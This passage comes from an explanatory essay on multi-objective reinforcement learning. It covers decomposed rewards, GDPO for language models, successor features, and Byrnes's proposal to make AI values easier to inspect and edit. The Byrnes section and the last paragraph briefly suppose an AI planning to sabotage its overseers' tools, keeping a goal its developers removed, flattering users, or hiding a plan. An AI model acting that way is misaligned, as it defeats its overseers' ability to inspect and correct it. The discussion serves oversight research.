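They first tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with ten places where fruit could appear. Five of the places, chosen at random, had fruit at the start of each episode, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it ate. One learner, a deep version of Q-learning known as DQN, used the total reward. HRA used ten rewards, one per place. Both had the same network, with ten groups of outputs that fed into a fixed sum. DQN was trained on the error in the sum, and HRA on the error in each group.

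This is close to a direct test of rerouting. DQN already observed the position of every fruit, so it could see which one it had just eaten, but HRA still learned clearly better. This is probably because the value of one fruit depends on only 200 combinations of the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, while the value of all the fruit together can depend on up to 63,800 combinations of position and remaining fruit. When van Seijen and colleagues gave each group of outputs only the inputs it needed, HRA improved further, but DQN got worse with the same network.

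They then applied HRA to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The table gives average scores for games that start from the same position each time and for games that start from random points in a human's game. A3C was a standard learning algorithm at the time.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, screen pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
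| A3C, objects in separate input channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier published result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

Separating the objects in A3C's observations made little difference. But we cannot credit HRA's whole lead to separate rewards, because its designers also built in a lot of knowledge. HRA learned nearly 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places on the maps. Its designers also set how much each object was worth, penalised contact with ghosts and added two special rules for exploration. When they added a component that memorised successful sequences of moves, HRA reached the maximum score of 999,990. The result of the fruit test is less impressive but easier to interpret.

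HRA can also learn the wrong policy. Suppose an agent can enter a booth that gives rewards of (0.75, 0.75) or a hall with two levers, one giving (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), of which it can pull only one. The goal is to maximize the sum of the two rewards, so the booth is better by 1.5 to 1. HRA's two value functions each give the hall a value of 1, but the first value depends on pulling the first lever and the second on pulling the other. The values add up to 2, so the agent chooses the hall and gets a total reward of 1. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that their target is generally not consistent with the best policy, but they accept this because it makes the values easier to learn.

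The error disappears if every component assumes the same next action, the one with the highest sum. The hall is then worth 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, attribute this approach to an earlier method called RD² and use it in their own, MD3QN. Instead of estimating only the average of each component's return, MD3QN learns the joint distribution of all the returns. From one observed step, it builds samples of what the returns could be,

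r + γZ

where r is the vector of rewards and Z is a sample of the vector return that the network predicts after the next action. It then adjusts the network so that its predictions for the current step resemble these samples.

A joint distribution can distinguish options that have the same averages. Suppose one route gives rewards of (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and another gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Each component averages 0.5 on both routes, but an owner who cares about the smaller of the two totals should take the first. The two routes would get the same value under MD3QN, because it picks the action with the highest expected sum. Zhang and colleagues use the additional detail as extra supervision to help the network learn a better representation of its situation. They prove that repeatedly applying the ideal version of the update would make the expected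 sum converge to the optimal value, and they report that MD3QN outperformed HRA on Atari games.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues found that separate components can also make learning harder. They adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network chooses actions and others estimate how good those actions are. Their version, SAC-D, estimates a value for each reward component. Every estimate is for the policy the agent is actually following, so the weighted sum of the estimates equals the value of the total reward, and SAC-D avoids HRA's mistake about the hall.

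A simple version of SAC-D nevertheless did significantly worse than SAC across eight simulated tasks. One cause was SAC's practice of taking the lower of two networks' estimates to avoid overconfidence. Suppose one network estimates the components as (3, 5) and the other as (4, 2), for totals of 8 and 6. Taking the lower number for each component gives (3, 2), and the total of 5 is more pessimistic than either network's. MacGlashan and colleagues instead kept both components from the network with the lower total. They also added CAGrad, a method that reduces conflicts when learning several predictions would change a shared network in different ways.

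With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. It did significantly better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacles. MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when it will outperform SAC. They wanted to understand why agents fail to learn, and the components were most useful for that.

In one task, for example, an agent had to land a spacecraft. Its predictions of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown because the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, while the observations did not change. Adding the time since the craft had stopped moving to the observations improved the predictions. The two-legged robot had a different problem. Early in training, the penalty for falling could teach it to stand still. Raising the weight of this penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1 helped the robot move forward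 sooner. A designer could also do this with a single reward, but each change of weight would then change what the value function had to predict. (Re-weighting components after training is a separate use.)

### Language models with several rewards

Developers now face the same choice when they train language models. A model's answer may receive one reward for being correct and another for being short or having the right format. Showing the model these rewards as observations cannot improve that answer, because they arrive after it has finished. A grader that checks answers against known solutions is also usually unavailable when people ask new questions. In practice, developers need to decide how the training algorithm should combine the rewards.

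A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to each question. It calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers have usually added them up and then calculated advantages from the total. In *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that adding the rewards first discards useful information.

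Two tests each give an answer a reward of 0 or 1. If the first of two answers fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so the second answer gets 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. GDPO then normalises across the whole batch of questions, which stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

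Another effect appears in larger groups. In the group of four answers below, one is correct and two have the right format. The last two columns give the advantages before GDPO's final step.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

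GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct one a larger advantage because correctness is rarer in this group. GDPO's advantages also do not depend on the units of each reward. If the format reward were 10 instead of 1, GRPO's advantage for the correct answer would fall to −0.77, while GDPO's advantages would not change. Shelton's voting method similarly prevents the resident from doubling her influence by doubling her rewards.

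GDPO does not preserve every difference. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers with the same total reward, two of which pass only the first test and one only the second. With equal weights, the advantages from the two rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward separately.

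Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of task. In the first, small models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3% accuracy but no correctly formatted outputs.

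In the second, three models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Across five benchmarks, GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On the AIME competition problems, the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and GRPO to 10.8%. This model's reward for correctness began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but continued to rise with GDPO.

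The third task added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, the methods passed similar shares of the tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

Changing the reward mattered about as much as changing the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the models' behaviour hardly changed, because being short was much easier than being correct. When they instead gave the length reward only to correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, although more answers were too long. The total reward was then 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct but long one and 2 for a correct and short one, which is an ordinary scalar reward.

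Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train models that search for information. *APE* (2026), which describes a system that improves prompts for image generators, uses GRPO for a single reward and GDPO for several. These choices show that developers find the method useful, but they are not independent tests of how much it helps.

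### One total, learned in different ways

Defenders of a single reward can accept these results, because all of these learners still combine the components into one number. HRA, MD3QN and SAC-D choose or improve actions using a sum of values. GDPO gives each answer one advantage and, as *APE* notes, differs from GRPO only in how it calculates that number. These methods offer faster or steadier learning, but none was built to pursue a goal that a scalar reward cannot express, such as maximizing the smaller of two expected totals.

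The reply needs a qualification for GDPO, whose normalisation gives a reward more influence when the answers to a question differ less on it. The effective weights therefore vary between questions and change as the model improves. If the model can satisfy every reward at once, this affects only the course of training. If the rewards conflict, GDPO may reach a different compromise from the one that maximises the original sum. Some of its advantage in the tool-calling test may also come from this change in weights, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

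Separate value functions don't require separate rewards either. Van Seijen and colleagues describe an earlier system called Horde, which learned many value functions in parallel. Each predicted the future total of a "pseudo-reward", which could be any informative signal. The delivery robot could likewise observe breakages, learn to predict how many would follow from each action, and combine that prediction with its forecast of travel time. SAC-D does the same calculation, except that here the designer would call the breakages observations. But if the designer adds the signals to the observations and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, the robot learns none of these predictions and has to learn as DQN did in the fruit test.

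## Changing and inspecting the goals after training

An owner may change her mind after her robot is trained. Suppose the delivery robot carries parcels down a ramp, which takes 8 minutes and breaks nothing. The stairs take 3 minutes but break an average of 0.5 parcels per trip. If each breakage counts as 15 extra minutes, the robot values the ramp at −8 and the stairs at −3 − 7.5 = −10.5. Then the owner insures the parcels and stops caring about breakages.

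If the robot has stored only the two totals, it cannot work out how much of the stairs' −10.5 came from breakages, so it has to learn from the new reward. In Q-learning with α = 0.1, each trip down the stairs closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the correct value of −3. The estimate passes −8 after four trips, but the robot makes those trips only when it explores. If it has stored separate estimates for the components, (−3, −0.5) for the stairs and (−8, 0) for the ramp, it can ignore the second number in each pair and take the stairs immediately.

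### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes (2021), in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, suggested building this ability into advanced AI systems. He objected that a single value doesn't show why an agent favours a plan, since a plan to sabotage its overseers' tools and a plan to think more efficiently may both just have a high value. With a single value, he added, behaviour also lags behind a change in reward. He imagined someone who suddenly stops enjoying admiration. This person would soon stop making jokes but might keep watching football for much longer, because watching it won friends' approval only indirectly. An AI system could similarly go on pursuing a goal that its developers had removed for safety reasons.

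His design has four parts:

1. The agent receives the components of the reward separately.
2. It learns one value function for each component.
3. When it compares plans, it adds up the components' values.
4. Its policy, which determines which plans come to mind, still learns from a single number, the total error in the reward predictions.

Byrnes acknowledges that none of this changes what the agent does until someone edits the sum. The developers can drop a component, change its weight, or replace the sum with another function. If they use the minimum, for example, the agent acts only if every component favours the plan. They can also see which components give a plan its value.

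Byrnes guesses that learning 20 values instead of one would add a few percent to the computation, while learning a separate policy for each component would multiply it several times. He therefore does not split the policy. After the goals are edited, the agent would still think of its old habits, but he expects it to reject them once it evaluates them. He also thinks the dangerous plans are the novel ones, which an agent would almost certainly evaluate before acting.

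This safeguard works only if the agent uses its value functions to choose actions. Many trained agents use their policy alone, and GRPO, the algorithm for language models described earlier, does not train a value function. Editing the weights would change such an agent's behaviour only after further training.

One commenter objected that an agent with a model of its environment does not have the lag. It can look ahead, see that admiration no longer brings any reward, and change its plans at once. Psychologists use this difference to tell whether a mouse in a maze is planning or following habits. Byrnes did not entirely agree, because he thinks the terms "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many designs. Still, the objection supports the case for rerouting, because a planner that can predict its observations can also predict the rerouted signals and combine them with any weights its owner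 chooses.

Other commenters pointed to earlier work, including Horde and successor features. One also questioned whether comparing plans requires a scalar, since any complete ordering would do. Byrnes accepted this but could not think of a practical scheme that was fundamentally different.

In August 2021, Byrnes added that he now believed the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what he had proposed, which made him more confident that the design would not require too many resources. This is his own hypothesis. Even if he is right, it supports his estimate of the resources needed more than his claims about control, because nobody adjusts a brain's weights from outside.

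He also says that after an edit the agent would calculate values as if the dropped component had never existed. This is overstated. The agent learned the remaining value functions while following its old policy, so they predict what happens if it keeps following that policy. For instance, the robot's estimate of its delivery time may be based on handling parcels gently for the rest of the shift.

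### Re-scoring known policies

Successor features make this limitation explicit, because each forecast belongs to a particular policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

The features φ describe the step, and the weights w describe the task. For a policy π, the successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of the features after taking action a in state s:

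ψ(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γφ(2) + γ²φ(3) + …]

where the number in parentheses is the step. The weights do not change from step to step, so we can take them out of the average:

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a)

If the weights change, the agent can recalculate the policy's value with one multiplication per feature and no new experience. An agent can learn the successor features ψ by treating each feature as a reward, as Horde did with its pseudo-rewards. The features can therefore be signals rerouted into the observations as well as components of a vector reward.

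Suppose the delivery robot has learned a hurried policy for owners who count a broken parcel as 5 minutes, and a careful policy for those who count it as 15. At the start of a shift, the hurried policy's successor features are (−40, −2) and the careful policy's are (−60, 0). For a new owner who counts a broken parcel as 12 minutes, the robot can work out that the hurried policy scores −64 and the careful one −60, so it should choose the careful one if these are its only options.

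A new owner may prefer a policy the robot has never learned. Suppose hurrying saves 14 minutes in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and breaks one parcel each time. If the owner counts each broken parcel as 10 lost minutes, both stored policies score −60. Hurrying only in the morning gives (−46, −1), which scores −56.

Barreto and colleagues' agent can find this third policy because it chooses again at each step instead of following one stored policy all day. For every possible action, it forecasts how well each stored policy would do afterwards, and it takes the action with the best forecast. In the morning, hurrying and then switching to the careful policy has the best forecast, and in the afternoon being careful does. Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalised policy improvement and prove that, if the forecasts are exact, it does at least as well as the best stored policy from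 every state.

The result can still fall short of the best policy for the new weights. Suppose instead that the robot has to choose one vehicle for the whole shift. A bicycle gives (−40, −2) and a handcart gives (−60, 0). A scooter in a shed one minute away gives (−48, −1), including the walk. At 10 minutes per parcel, the scooter is best, with a score of −58. But at 5 minutes per parcel, a robot standing at the shed should go back for the bicycle, and at 15 it should go back for the handcart. Under either stored policy, a trip to the shed therefore only wastes two minutes. Its predicted score at the new weights is −62, compared with −60 for taking the bicycle or handcart directly, so the robot never goes to the shed.

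Barreto and colleagues limit the possible loss to

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, "distance" is how far the new weights are from the nearest weights the agent has trained on, and ε is the largest error in its forecasts. The bound is loose. If γ = 0.95 and the feature and weight vectors have a length of at most 1, no return can exceed 20. With exact forecasts and a distance of 0.1, the agent might still lose as much as 4.

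The method did well in two experiments. In one, an agent crossed four rooms and collected objects whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the method's average return was more than twice that of a simpler way of reusing old policies, which got about twice as much as Q-learning. In the other, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so Barreto and colleagues had built in what it needed to predict for the new ones.

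### Showing the agent the weights

A defender of a single reward can reply by putting the weights into the observation. The designer draws new weights at the start of each shift, shows them to the agent, and pays the weighted sum:

observation (o, r₁, …, rₖ, w) and reward r′ = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ

The next table shows what the hurried policy, the careful policy and the policy of hurrying only in the morning score when a parcel counts for 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

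| Minutes per parcel | Hurried | Morning only | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −50 | −51 | −60 |
| 10 | −60 | −56 | −60 |
| 15 | −70 | −61 | −60 |

If the three weights are equally likely, an agent that ignores the displayed weight can average at most −56, by hurrying only in the morning. An agent that uses the weight can pick the best policy in each row and average about −55.3. No other behaviour scores as high, so maximising this one reward requires the agent to learn all three policies.

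The same argument works for any set of linear goals. Let p(w) be the probability of drawing the weights w, and let π(w) be what the policy does when it sees them. The expected total reward is

Σ p(w) × E[w₁G₁ + … + wₖGₖ under π(w)]

where Σ is the sum over all the weights. What the agent does under one set of weights does not restrict what it does under another, so it maximises the sum by maximising every term. The resulting policy contains a best policy for each w, which makes it a coverage set for linear goals. (If the weights vary continuously, the agent could neglect isolated values without lowering its average, but not a whole range.) The argument extends to nonlinear goals under ESR if the observation identifies the function f and includes the running tally, and the agent receives the telescoping reward. A scalar reward therefore doesn't have to encode one fixed weighting, as Vamplew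 and colleagues claimed.

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) gave a deep network the reward weights as an input. Earlier methods had done this with simpler models. In their main test, a cart burns fuel to mine and sell two kinds of ore while the prices change. The prices fall into seven ranges, each with its own best policy.

Their network takes the weights as input but still predicts a vector of values. They compared it with a purely scalar version, which predicts only the weighted total. The table shows average regret per episode, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return under the current weights, so lower is better. The middle column shows results with an added memory that deliberately keeps a wide variety of past episodes.

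| Learner | Rare changes | Rare changes, varied memory | Constant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shown, vector values, trained on current and past weights | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 |
| Weights shown, vector values, trained on past weights | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| Weights shown, scalar values, trained on past weights | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.435 |
| Weights not shown, vector values | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 |

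The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both learners choose their training weights in the same way. Predicting separate values lowered regret in every column. The scalar learner did slightly worse than the one that never saw the weights. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the best possible policy, but it suggests that showing an agent the weights may help little if its algorithm learns only the total.

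Even the scalar learner needed the separate signals in its records, because it practised for other prices by recalculating the rewards of old experiences with different weights. An agent can also do this if its designer has moved the signals into its observations.

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) makes better use of what an agent learns under other weights. When the algorithm updates its estimate for one set of weights, it searches over both the next actions and the behaviour learned for other weights, and uses the combination that is best under the current weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan prove that the ideal version of this update converges to values that are optimal for every linear weighting.

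They tested it on a tree with 64 fruits. Each fruit contained different amounts of six nutrients and was the best choice for some weighting of them. On a scale where 1 means finding all the best fruits and no others, their method scored 0.987, compared with 0.914 for Abels and colleagues' method. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, their method's average score was about twice as high (321 versus 163), although both methods' scores varied widely between runs.

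The trained agent could also infer hidden weights by trying different ones and watching a single scalar reward. On the tree, it put 96% of the weight on protein after 15 episodes of a task where only protein counted. It was less reliable in Super Mario, where the correct objective had the largest weight in only three of the five tasks after 100 episodes.

### Language models with adjustable goals

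Developers can also tell a language model what to aim for before it writes an answer. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored existing answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, wrote the scores into the prompts, and trained a model to reproduce the answers. This went further than rerouting does, because the scores became part of the observation and the training involved no reward to maximise. The model then generated new answers near the best available trade-offs, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring ones.

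A user of this model gives each objective a weight, and a formula converts the weights into target scores. When there are two objectives, the target for an objective with a weight of at least 0.5 is its maximum score, and the target for one with a weight of 0.3 is 60% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method achieved better trade-offs than using reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of five weightings. It took 54 to 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning. The paper warns that malicious users could ask for harmful scores.

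*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) comes closer to the design in the proof. Its prompts begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning maximises the corresponding weighted sum, although the algorithm still calculates a separate advantage for each objective before combining them. The results depended on which weights the model trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a much narrower range of trade-offs. Training on extreme weights restored that range.

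During training, MAESTRO shifts practice toward the reward weightings on which the model is currently doing worst. In its developers' own comparisons, on tasks with at most three objectives, it found the best trade-offs on most tasks, with the largest gains on weightings that a fixed schedule neglects. They report that training took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting.

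*One Model for All* (2026) also presents a single model that is trained once and lets users choose among trade-offs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that reward weights written in a prompt may give only limited control and that the exact wording can matter. Some methods avoid these problems by using the reward weights to alter the network's parameters directly.

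### New weights, new objectives and reasons

Both routes can handle weights that were not used in training. With successor features, an agent can score its stored policies under any weights, and it is guaranteed to match the best of them if its forecasts are accurate. A network that takes weights as input may find a better policy in between, but it has no such guarantee, as the loss of trade-offs in Lee and colleagues' test illustrates.

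Abels and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison, because one learner stored a network for each useful policy and re-scored the policies whenever prices changed. They describe this as similar to learning with successor features, although the learner chose one stored policy as a starting point instead of comparing them at every step. When prices changed rarely and both learners had the varied memory, regret by the end was about the same, at 0.063 for the stored policies and 0.068 for the single network. When prices changed constantly, the stored policies had much higher overall regret, at 0.718 compared with 0.222. None of the stored networks had time to learn accurate values, so the scores were unreliable.

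A new objective is harder to handle, both for a robot that re-scores stored policies and for one whose policy takes weights as input. Suppose the delivery robot's owner starts to care about noise. The first robot can't re-score its policies for noise if it has never predicted it, and the second robot's policy has no input for it. If the first robot has been recording noise among its observations, it can use those records to learn a noise forecast for each stored policy, and then re-score the policies without changing them. The second robot has to train its policy again with the extra weight. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the known features. These guarantees are presumably useful only if some combination of those features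 comes close to the new reward.

Separate values have a clearer advantage when someone wants to know why an agent prefers a plan. In the opening example, they show directly that 7.5 of the 10.5 points against the stairs come from breakages. An owner whose robot takes the weights as input can instead set the weight on breakages to zero and see whether the robot switches to the stairs.

In principle, she can also recover the separate forecasts from a scalar value function that covers all weights. If each broken parcel counts as 4 minutes, the best shift scores −48, and if it counts as 5, the best shift scores −50. The difference of 2 is the expected number of broken parcels. This works wherever a small change in the weight leaves the best policy the same. But a trained network only approximates these values, and small errors in two nearby values can produce a large error in their difference.

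Neither method reveals how a plan will earn its reward. If an assistant values a plan because it expects the user's approval, the approval component will be high whether the assistant intends to do good work or to flatter the user. Byrnes hoped only to make the value function somewhat useful for inspection, and he reported no experiments. MacGlashan and colleagues used separate values to diagnose learning failures, but they did not test whether these values would expose a plan the agent had reason to hide.
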